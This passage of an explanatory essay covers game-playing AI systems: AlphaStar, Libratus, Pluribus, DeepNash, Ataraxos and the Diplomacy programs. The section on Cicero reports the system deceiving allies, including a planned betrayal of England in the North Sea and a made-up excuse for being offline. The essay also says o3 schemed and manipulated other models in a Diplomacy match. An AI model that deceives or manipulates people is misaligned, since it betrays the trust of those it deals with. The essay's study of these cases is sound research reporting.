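In the smaller experiment, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. During the full training run, the main exploiters became less successful over time, which suggests weaknesses were becoming harder to find. The main agents also beat a growing share of 17 test strategies left out of their training.

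Vinyals and colleagues also counted cycles in which agent A usually beats agent B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. In games between agents playing Protoss, one of the three races, they found about 3 million cycles that included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone. The league had more exploiters than main agents, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, newer main agents consistently beat older ones, as they should if training was making progress.

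The method depends on strong exploiters. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to build a similar league with less computing power. Giving the exploiters as many training steps as DeepMind gave its own would have taken more than ten days per round. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly keep up with the main agent and fell further behind as training continued.

### The ladder result

DeepMind tested AlphaStar in 2019 on Battle.net, the official online service for StarCraft II, which ranks players on a public ladder. The final version won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. Because Battle.net matches players with opponents of similar strength, even the best players lose often, so ratings are more informative than win rates. AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, all in Grandmaster, the highest of the ladder's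 seven divisions. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who advised DeepMind, averaged 6,336 over 200 recent games.

AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part but did not know which games were against it. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of testing when the anonymity failed. Anonymity made the measurement of strength fair, but it also kept opponents from studying AlphaStar and returning with a plan. They could still adapt during a game, and they brought a wide variety of strategies. The ladder result therefore shows that AlphaStar could handle many different skilled opponents, but it provides little evidence about how it would do against opponents who had prepared for it.

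### Adaptation during training

Before AlphaStar met any human on the ladder, the league did much of what an adapting opponent would do. A person who studies a rival looks for a weakness, practises exploiting it and uses it in the next match. In the league, a main exploiter found a weakness in the main agent, and the main agent then trained against it. This cycle repeated for 44 days.

No learner in the league needed a goal that lasted beyond one game. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the three kinds of learner differed only in which opponents they faced, when the system saved copies of them, and how likely it was to reset them. DeepMind describes the exploiters as training partners that help the main agent improve, but they were rewarded for winning the current game, not for helping. They helped because DeepMind had chosen the main agent as their opponent.

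Training AlphaStar did require a coordinating program to keep track of events from one game to the next. The coordinator estimated how often each player beat each of the others, arranged new games and reset the exploiters. It followed rules that DeepMind had written and did not play StarCraft II. The long-term effort to make AlphaStar harder to beat was DeepMind's, and the coordinator carried it out.

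This approach needs an accurate simulation of the contest that takes little compute to run. DeepMind ran 16,000 games at once for each of the league's 12 learners, and losing a game had no consequence beyond the computing time used. Training also has to generate the strategies opponents might use, because the player does not learn after deployment. Blizzard, which makes StarCraft II, told players in its notice *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that AlphaStar would not learn from its games against them. As with AlphaGo, a weakness that an opponent found in one game would still be there in the next.

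## Can a system win without modelling its opponents?

In a two-player zero-sum game, some strategies have no weakness that an opponent can exploit. Even an opponent who knows such a strategy in advance cannot push the player's average result below a fixed level. The strongest poker and Stratego programs are designed to approximate such a strategy, which requires no information about the particular opponent.

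### What an equilibrium guarantees

Suppose one player uses strategy $x$ and the other uses $y$. Let $u(x,y)$ be the amount the first player wins on average, which is also the amount the second player loses. A strategy may be *mixed*, meaning that the player chooses actions at random with set probabilities. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the *minimax theorem*, which holds for any such game with a finite number of moves:

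$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y) \;=\; v.$$

On the left side, the first player reveals $x$, and the second player picks the most damaging reply. On the right side, the second player reveals $y$ first. The two sides are equal, so a player with a good mixed strategy does no worse by revealing it first. The first player has a strategy that wins at least $v$ on average against anyone, and the second has one that loses at most $v$ on average. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

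In a small bluffing game, for example, two players each put one chip in the pot. The first player draws a card that is equally likely to be a winner or a loser, looks at it, and either shows it or bets one more chip. If the first player bets, the second can call by adding a chip or fold and give up the pot. At equilibrium, the first player bets with every winning card and with one losing card in three, and the second player calls two bets in three.

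If the second player always folds, the first player's average winnings are

$$\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac13 \cdot 1 - \tfrac23 \cdot 1\right) = \tfrac13.$$

If the second player always calls, they are

$$\tfrac12(2) + \tfrac12\left(-\tfrac13 \cdot 2 - \tfrac23 \cdot 1\right) = \tfrac13.$$

Any mixture of calling and folding also gives the first player an average of a third of a chip, so the second player gains nothing by knowing how often the first one bluffs. A similar calculation shows that a second player who calls two-thirds of bets never loses more than a third of a chip on average. A player who alternates seats and plays the equilibrium in both therefore averages at least $v$ in one seat and at least $-v$ in the other, or at least zero overall.

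The bluffs have to come at the right frequency. As one of the developers of Ataraxos put it, "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it" (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

The guarantee holds only on average, so an equilibrium player can still lose a hand, or a whole evening, to bad cards. It also applies only to a true equilibrium, which the methods that trained the Dota 2 and StarCraft II systems were not certain to reach. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the two poker programs described below, suggest this may be why people learned to beat those systems after more practice.

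### Finding an equilibrium through regret

Solving the bluffing game takes a few lines of algebra, but larger games need a method that improves by repetition. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced one such method, *regret matching*, in 2000, and *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) describes it. After each round, the player works out how much better each alternative would have done, which is that alternative's *regret*. The player keeps a running total of regret for each action and chooses the next action with probabilities proportional to the positive totals.

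In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. In the next round, the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player chooses scissors and the opponent plays rock, rock would have tied and paper would have won, which adds 1 to rock's total and 2 to paper's. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are then 1, 3 and 2, so the new probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

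These probabilities keep shifting in response to the opponent, and two copies of the method can chase each other around the same cycle that troubles ordinary self-play. Their average over all rounds does settle down. Regret matching makes each player's average regret per round shrink towards zero, whatever the other player does. Suppose two copies have played until neither has an average regret above $\varepsilon$, and the first has won $\bar u$ per round. Then:

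- No strategy could have won the first player more than $\bar u + \varepsilon$ against the second player's average strategy.
- No strategy could have held the first player's average strategy below $\bar u - \varepsilon$.

If both players use their average strategies, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the averages approach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the probability of each move approaches a third.

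In a poker hand, each player makes a series of decisions while seeing only some of the cards. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) extended the idea to such games in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, using a method called *counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR. The program keeps a separate regret total for every situation that a player can tell apart, such as holding two kings and facing a large bet after the first round. It weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices would be to lead to that situation if the player tried to reach it. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that keeping all of these regrets low also keeps the regret for the whole strategy low, so self-play with CFR approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

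The poker programs use a version that samples hands. The program deals a hand, plays it against itself, then reviews one player's decisions. Because it has both players' strategies, it can calculate what each alternative would have earned. Suppose folding would have earned 0, calling 3 and raising −1, and the program was choosing each a third of the time, for an average of 2/3. It adds 7/3 to the regret total for calling, and subtracts 2/3 from the total for folding and 5/3 from the total for raising. It will then call more often the next time that situation arises.

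### Libratus and repairs overnight

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, too many for any computer to go through even once. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) describes how Brown and Sandholm's program, Libratus, instead began by solving a simplified game that allowed only certain bet sizes and treated similar hands as identical. For the last betting round, it sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. The solution to this simplified game, which the paper calls the *blueprint*, was detailed for the early betting rounds and rough for the later ones.

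When a hand reached the later rounds, Libratus computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of it, a step known as *re-solving*. Unlike a Go program, a poker program can't just search from the current position and ignore positions that did not arise, because the right way to play one set of cards depends on what the player would have done with others. For example, betting with the best possible cards earns little if the opponent knows that the player bets with nothing else.

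Earlier programs re-solved on the assumption that the opponent was following the blueprint, so an opponent could exploit them by playing differently. Libratus dropped that assumption and estimated how much the opponent would have earned against the blueprint with each hand they might hold. It then solved an altered game in which the opponent could either take that amount and stop or play on against the new strategy. A good solution makes playing on no more profitable than stopping, so the opponent gains nothing by steering play towards the parts of the game that Libratus re-solves. The protection is approximate because the amounts are estimates.

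Brown and Sandholm tested this on versions of poker small enough to calculate *exploitability* exactly. Exploitability is how much a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. The table gives it in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
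| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Re-solving that assumes the opponent follows the blueprint | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving without that assumption | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

The older method did best in the smallest game, but in the large two-round game it was almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint alone. The safer method was less exploitable than the blueprint in all three games. In another test, an opponent could make bets that the blueprint did not include. Rounding those bets to the nearest size in the blueprint gave an exploitability of 1,465, and re-solving with the actual bet reduced it to 119.

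Nobody could calculate Libratus's exploitability in the full game, so its defence had to be tested by playing skilled opponents. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. It won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, for a total of $1,766,250 in chips (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*). Brown and Sandholm calculate that, if the hands were independent, the probability of luck producing a result like this was 0.0002. Libratus also beat each professional individually.

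According to Communications of the ACM, the professionals spent the match looking for weaknesses in Libratus. Unusual bet sizes were promising because, in the early betting rounds, Libratus usually rounded an unfamiliar bet to the nearest size in its blueprint, which left small errors. Each night, it selected first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often that day and that were far from any in the blueprint. It computed replies to them, and in the morning it added to the blueprint the ones it had solved well enough.

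Libratus used the professionals' bets to identify which parts of the game needed work, but this was mostly not an attempt to profile them. The new replies came from the same equilibrium calculation as the blueprint and would have worked against anybody. The partial exception was a set of replies that assumed the opponent would always choose the new bet size. That assumption made them riskier, so Libratus used them only if the opponent chose that size most of the time.

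DeepMind's researchers had to retrain AlphaGo between matches. Libratus did part of that work itself, using what it learned one day to play better the next. Its repairs depended on which bets its opponents had made, not on who was winning. A program can therefore correct itself over a 20-day match even though it calculates only how to play a single hand.

### DeepNash and Ataraxos

The re-solving methods used in poker need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A hold'em player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways. DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, did not use search. Its training method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Once the policy settles, it becomes the new reference and the process repeats. The penalty damps the cycles of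 ordinary self-play and moves the policy towards an equilibrium.

DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash was very hard to exploit and had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, a website for playing Stratego. Sokota and colleagues discount that ranking because most of the strongest players had left the site by then, and those who remained did not know they were facing a program, let alone one whose fixed strategy they could safely attack the same way again. At the 2023 world championship, where its opponents knew this, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Pim Niemeijer.

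Ataraxos, which Sokota and colleagues published in *Nature* on September 30, 2026, beat Niemeijer with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. It also damps its self-play, but the amount changes during training. It starts with large updates and a strong penalty that keeps its play varied, then reduces both. Sokota and colleagues found that relaxing the penalty too quickly produced fast early progress but left the program predictable, which often made it easy to exploit.

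This proved much cheaper than DeepNash's method:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training time | 2 to 3 months | 1 week, plus 4 days for the network that estimates hidden pieces |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

DeepNash's cost is approximate because one of its developers gave the training time from memory, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

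Visitors to the 2025 world championship won 2 of 40 games against Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, in which each side has 8 pieces instead of 40, and Niemeijer had longer to look for weaknesses in it. He first played 50 games against the program without search, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing 3. He then played 50 against the full program, with search, which arranged its pieces in the same way and moved in a similar style. He won 14, lost 31 and drew 5. The effect of his experience is hard to isolate because the program changed, but whatever he had learned helped him less than search helped the program.

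### Estimating pieces and profiling people

Ataraxos models something about its opponent, because its *belief network* estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are before each move. For example, a piece that has moved cannot be a bomb, and one that keeps retreating from a strong attacker is probably weaker.

The network learned these patterns from games that Ataraxos played against itself, in which the true pieces were available to check its estimates. It therefore estimates what the pieces would probably be if Ataraxos had been playing the other side and had made these moves. For the same board and sequence of moves, its estimates are the same whether the opponent is Niemeijer or a beginner. Ataraxos kept no profile of Niemeijer, which would have drawn on his earlier games and recorded facts such as how often he bluffs with a weak piece.

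The risk is that people play differently from Ataraxos, so the estimates may be wrong. Sokota and colleagues trained the belief network with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to help it cope with unfamiliar positions. They also penalised the search for straying too far from the move that the policy would have chosen by itself. They then measured how much each part contributed:

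| Version of Ataraxos | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full program | 2,218 |
| With estimates that assume the opponent moves at random | 2,148 |
| Without search | 2,095 |
| With search, but without the penalty for straying from the policy | 1,733 |

Good estimates of the hidden pieces helped only modestly. Under the usual rating formula, a 70-point advantage means winning about 60% of the time, though such ratings are imprecise in Stratego because strong players randomise so much. The last row shows that, without the penalty, the program played much worse with search than with no search at all. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search predicted the opponent's moves using Ataraxos's own style of play, and so exploited quirks that other opponents did not share. Relying heavily on a detailed model of the opponent is therefore dangerous when the real opponent plays differently.

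### Weak opponents

An equilibrium strategy avoids losing on average, but it may win less than it could. In the bluffing game, it earns only a third of a chip per hand against a second player who always folds, while betting with every card would earn a full chip. In rock-paper-scissors, it only ties on average against someone who always plays rock.

A player who tries to collect that extra profit becomes exploitable. If the first player starts betting with every card and the second player notices and starts calling, the first player's average winnings fall from one chip to zero, below the third of a chip that the equilibrium guaranteed. Brown and Sandholm add that, outside small games, existing methods for exploiting an opponent need far more hands than a person would to work out how the opponent plays.

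Equilibrium play usually gives up less in complicated games, because most mistakes lose something even against an equilibrium strategy. Libratus won by a large margin this way. But some contests, such as poker tournaments with many amateurs, reward whoever takes the most from weak players, and there a good profile of each opponent could decide the result. A program that built such profiles would need to remember how each person plays, but it would not need a goal that lasted beyond the hand.

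### Why Pluribus won with six players

With three or more players, the guarantee fails even if everyone plays an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. If three players stand on a ring marked like a clock face, 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, and so are 1, 5 and 9, and 2, 6 and 10. If each player picks a spot from a different equilibrium, they might end up at 12, 5 and 10. The players at 12 and 10 are then only two hours apart, although each of them followed an equilibrium. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

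When two players compete for a fixed total, an opponent can hurt a player only by gaining the same amount. With three players, an opponent can make a move that hurts both itself and the player while benefiting the third. Equilibrium strategies don't protect against this, and nobody knows an efficient way to calculate them for large games of this kind.

Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on the guarantee for Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit hold'em, and aimed only to beat professionals. They used CFR again to compute a blueprint through self-play. This took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play, Pluribus searched for a better strategy using two ordinary processors, but it did not adapt to the habits of particular opponents.

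In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The professionals kept the same aliases throughout, so they could study one another's habits, and they shared $50,000 according to how well they did. After a correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. That is a very high rate against players of this standard, but it is less than two standard errors above zero, so the evidence that Pluribus had an advantage is only moderately strong.

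In a second experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each, and the copies won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand from them, with a standard error of 15 thousandths. The copies could not deliberately work together because none had any information about who the others were.

Pluribus succeeded partly because CFR keeps some useful properties with more than two players. Average regret still shrinks, and the method still learns to avoid actions that are always worse than some alternative. The search also discouraged predictable play by letting each player choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint, and versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. A lopsided strategy would do badly against at least one of these. Before acting on its real hand, Pluribus also worked out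 what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so its bets gave away little.

Poker itself probably helped Pluribus too. In many hands, all but two players fold early, and the rest of the hand is close to a two-player game. The rules forbid collusion, and the payments gave each professional a reason to do better than the other humans at the table. Brown and Sandholm did not test Pluribus against five people who had agreed to work against it. Such agreements are a normal part of play in Diplomacy.

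## What changes when winning depends on other players' cooperation?

In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 *supply centres*. Each player starts with three or four, and a player who reaches 18 wins outright. Every turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, who can make agreements but are not bound by them. Then all the players write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them at the same time.

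One unit attacking one defender produces a standoff. The attack succeeds if a second unit supports it, and that unit may belong to another player. Players start with so few units that they can rarely advance without help from other players, who are also their rivals.

Most games end without an outright winner. A common scoring rule then gives a player with $C_i$ centres a share of

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

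Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would receive about 61%, 24% and 15% of the score. The average over seven players is 14.3%. Because the rule squares the centre counts, a large lead brings a disproportionately large share, which gives players a reason to attack their allies late in the game.

### Why self-play fails

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play alone to train a program called DORA to play a version of Diplomacy without conversation. They first tried it with two players, France against Austria. After a correction for luck, DORA scored 78% against top players of this two-player version, who could practise against it beforehand.

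With seven players, the method produced a program that did well only when playing with copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues compared it with SearchBot, an earlier program built from human games, and with a second DORA they trained the same way from a different random start.

| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
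| First DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | First DORA | 3.2% |

The trouble comes from conventions. Suppose two allies each have a unit beside an enemy province. Either can attack while the other supports, and both arrangements work equally well. If both attack, they block each other, and if both support, nothing happens. Self-play rewards copies of one program for matching each other, so they will settle on one arrangement, but it doesn't reward them for matching people, who may have settled on the other. More computing power would not help, because the program has already found a good answer for the partners it trained with.

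Language is the extreme case, because two programs could coordinate perfectly using a code they invented, but no human ally would understand it.

### Planning that stays close to human play

A program that only imitates people avoids this problem but plays worse than the experts it copies. Jacob, Wu and colleagues combined imitation with planning in a method called *piKL*, which *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes. It starts from an *anchor policy* $\tau$, a network trained to predict what people do. If $Q(a)$ is the expected result of action $a$, piKL looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

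$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The first sum is the average result. The second, the *KL divergence*, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from human play, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. The solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big).$$

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time and the second 10%, but the second is better, so $\tau = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $Q = (0, 1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights are 0.9 and $0.1 \times e \approx 0.27$, so the better action has a probability of about 23%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the better action's weight is $0.1 \times e^{10} \approx 2{,}203$, and its probability is over 99%. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more the player favors the better action over the one people usually choose.

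In Diplomacy, $Q$ depends on what the other six players do. The program therefore calculates a policy for every player, recalculates each player's results against those policies, and repeats both steps, averaging as it goes.

AlphaStar's training included a similar penalty, but here the penalty also helps predict partners. Search improved both the predictions and the play. In Go, Jacob and colleagues found that search raised the share of professional moves predicted correctly from 57.8% to 58.5%. The gain is small, but it suggests that good players' moves reflect calculation that pure imitation misses.

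In October 2022, the month before Cicero, Meta published Diplodocus, a program that plays Diplomacy without messages and uses an extended form of piKL. Diplodocus models other players with a range of $\lambda$ values, some of them high, but chooses its own moves with a low one. It therefore predicts that others will follow human habits, but can depart from those habits in its own play.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, who knew a program was playing but not which player it was. The two versions scored 27% and 26%, ranking first and third among the 43 participants that played at least five games. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show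 that Diplodocus was better than the best humans in the tournament. But three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which program was which all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like as an ally.

Diplodocus stayed near human conventions but could still make surprising moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert recalls it moving into one of Austria's home centres early in a game, which players would often take as an act of war.

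### How Cicero turned plans into messages

Cicero added conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), describe a language model joined to a planner, which work together in four steps:

1. **Prediction.** An imitation network reads the board and the conversation and estimates what each player will do. The program uses these estimates as anchors and adjusts them with piKL.
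2. **Planning.** Cicero picks the action with the best expected result against the predicted moves, with a slight preference for actions that fit what it and the other player have said.
3. **Writing.** The language model receives an *intent*, which consists of Cicero's planned move and a move for the person it is writing to. For the recipient, Cicero considers moves that the person is reasonably likely to make and selects the one most useful to itself.
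4. **Filtering.** Other programs reject messages that are nonsensical, that contradict the plan or that would damage Cicero's position.

Cicero repeated this process whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played its latest plan.

To teach the language model to follow intents, Meta used 40,408 human games containing almost 13 million messages. The players had not recorded what they were planning when they wrote each message, so Meta trained a network to predict the moves the writer and recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. Meta trained this network only on turns in which the player seemed to be telling the truth, so that the predicted moves would match what the message said.

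The plan made the messages better. Experts rated unfiltered messages written for 126 situations. They judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its planned moves, compared with 76% of those from a version that saw neither the plan nor the board. They rated 37% of Cicero's messages as notably high in quality, compared with 21% of the other version's.

Cicero also changed its plans in response to messages. In one test position, it was playing France and offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and pulled back its own. When England instead replied that it could not trust France, Cicero predicted an attack and struck first. When England asked it to leave two provinces in return for peace, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place, because moving them would have left France exposed.

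Cicero had no lie detector for incoming messages. Instead, it relied on a promise roughly to the extent that the player's interests made it believable. In the example with two actions, if the first is keeping a promise and the second is breaking it, the promise raises $\tau$ for the first. But if breaking the promise would benefit the player enough, $Q$ shifts the prediction back toward the second.

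### The league

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. It sent 5,277 messages in 72 hours of play. It averaged a score of 25.8% and ranked second of the 19 participants who played at least five games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

Bakhtin and colleagues point out that Cicero's average score was more than double the human average of 12.4%. This comparison slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because scores in a game add up to 100% and its own success lowered everyone else's. Seven equal players would average 14.3%, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that. The five-minute limit on negotiation each turn favours a program that can write to six people quickly, and it may also have hidden Cicero's mistakes.

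### Did it win by tactics or by talking?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 further games in which two to four people, who knew they would face Cicero, played with copies of it in the other seats. Cicero won 20 games, but its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally skilled. The average number of centres at the end is better evidence. Cicero averaged more than the humans with all seven powers, sometimes by a wide margin, such as 7.9 centres to 1.0 as Austria and 6.9 to 1.1 as Turkey. Some of that gap may exist because copies of Cicero cooperate easily with one another.

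To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues had people enter their planned moves before each round of talks. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient made the suggested move and had not already planned it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts.

In another 180 games, played entirely between copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. In some games the three exchanged normal messages, in others only the parts about moves, and in others random messages from old games. The best kind of message added 0.2 of a centre more than random messages did, which is well within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. People would probably react worse to random messages than Cicero did, so the experiment does not show that its conversation was useless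 in the league. But together with the persuasion results, it suggests that Cicero owed most of its success to choosing good moves.

### The dispute over deception

Meta said its planner had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, went further, saying it would never intentionally backstab. Park, Goldstein and colleagues searched the game records and disagreed in *AI Deception* (2023).

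In their main example, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had arranged the attack before making this promise, so a change of mind cannot explain the promise. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and, when asked why, said it had expected Russia to attack. After a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

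Part of the disagreement is about what "deception" means. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. This definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero by what its messages led people to accept, and so counts it as deceptive even though its developers aimed for honesty.

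Cicero's design explains how honest training could produce such behaviour. The language model based each message on Cicero's plan at the time, which could change a minute later. Filters removed messages that would hurt Cicero's position, including those that warned a victim of an attack. Another filter, for messages that contradicted the plan, caught only 65% of them in a small test. The girlfriend story had nothing to do with a move and most likely came from imitating how people chat during games.

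Promises also had little effect on Cicero's own choice of moves. When it chose a move, it added $\lambda \log \tau(a)$ to the expected score, where $\tau(a)$ is the move's predicted probability given the conversation and $\lambda = 0.003$. If the conversation made keeping a promise nine times as likely as breaking it, this term favored keeping it by $0.003 \times \ln 9$, or about 0.007, on a scale where an outright win is worth 1. Cicero would break the promise for any larger expected gain.

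The evidence on how often Cicero broke its promises is more favorable to Meta. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to compare promised moves with actual orders. The program flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough, because only about half of the flags were correct and the program missed vaguer promises, such as an alliance. The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and 7.1% of those from humans.

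"Largely honest" is therefore defensible as a comparison with human Diplomacy players, who lie a good deal. The claim that Cicero never backstabbed can be defended only by relying entirely on the word "intentionally". The North Sea game matters more to the wider argument than the averages do, because Cicero deceived an ally over several messages while pursuing an objective that ended with the game.

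### Trust that lasts one game

Cicero played 40 games in a league that hid usernames, and Meta did not tell the players that one of them was a program until the research was over. Each game had six opponents, so the 82 people Cicero faced played it about three times on average. They could not recognise it from earlier games and refuse to deal with it, and Cicero could not recognise them either, because its only input was the moves and messages of the current game.

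This arrangement changes how much a player loses by betraying an ally. Suppose attacking an ally adds 10 percentage points to today's score, but the ally remembers and lowers the attacker's score by 2 points in each of the next ten games. The attacker loses 10 points overall across the eleven games, but gains 10 if the objective covers only today's game. Cicero's league games also ended at a fixed date, so nobody could punish an attack on the last turn.

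Even within a game, Cicero took only limited account of trust. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it modeled how its messages might affect the current turn's moves, but not how they might affect a relationship later. If it broke a promise, the victim's angry reply would change its predictions, but Cicero would not have taken that anger into account beforehand.

Anonymity also protected Cicero. In Meta's earlier games without messages, some people tried to work out which player was the program so they could attack it. In the later games, where people knew that Cicero was present, they became fairly good at recognising it and lied to it more than to each other. They marked 273 of roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero as lies (5.3%), compared with 45 of roughly 2,280 messages to other people (2.0%). Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this to players believing that Cicero did not hold grudges.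 If so, the players had noticed its bounded objective and were taking advantage of it.

A league where players use public names and meet repeatedly would be a harder test. Remembering each partner's past behaviour would not be enough, because a program whose objective covers only the current game gains nothing by protecting its own reputation. Developers could give the program a longer objective by training it on its results over a whole season, or they could build in a rule that it keeps its promises. With the rule, the developers would consider the effect on later games, and the program would not have to. The rule would probably work well enough for clear promises about moves, but less well for the vague understandings on which most alliances rest.

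### Language models at the board

Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters and needed a separate planner. Researchers have since tried giving the whole game to general-purpose language models. *SPIN-Bench* (March 2025) reported that only three of the models it tested, OpenAI's o1, o1-preview and GPT-4o, could finish even a minimal version of Diplomacy.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) soon overcame that limit in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. They improved their text description of the board until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably complete full games, including the conversation, without special training. Larger models played best. *DipLLM* (2025) instead trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, specifically for the version of Diplomacy without messages.

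More recent work looks at how the models negotiate. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) used a language model to label the tactics in people's and models' messages and compared them with success in the game. O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a related game of conquest and collected more than 16,000 private conversations from over 1,100 games. Patel (November 2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret team must mislead everyone else. The models ran elaborate joint deceptions and also uncovered them, but Patel found weaknesses in their long-range strategy.

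Patel's models played one another, so their results, like DORA's, may not carry over to games with people. Models trained on similar text may share conventions that a human partner does not. The risk is smaller than it was for DORA, because language models learn from human writing, but success among models is still weak evidence of skill at gaining people's cooperation.

These models also get their objective from a different source than Cicero did. Cicero's planner had trained on the score of a Diplomacy game, whereas a general-purpose model is told in its instructions to try to win, and it may not try very hard. When the company Every had several models play Diplomacy against each other in 2025, OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated the others, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory. Claude's preference for peace, which fits the game's objective poorly, most likely came from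 its general training.

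## How much work did people put in for each game?

For each of the six systems that supply most of the evidence, developers built or obtained a simulator, decided what the program would observe and which actions it could take, and often gave it some knowledge of how to play. This took far more work than getting a general-purpose language model to play Diplomacy, which it can now do from a written description of the board.

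| System | Human games used in training | Other work specific to the game |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | About 30 million positions from strong amateurs | Hand-designed descriptions of the board |
| OpenAI Five | None | Rewards for gold, survival and destroyed buildings; scripts for shopping; a reduced choice of heroes |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 games | Human build orders; a league of training partners; limits on speed |
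| Pluribus | None | Groups of similar hands; a short list of bet sizes |
| Cicero | 40,408 games, with their messages | Filters for messages; a network that guessed the plans behind them |
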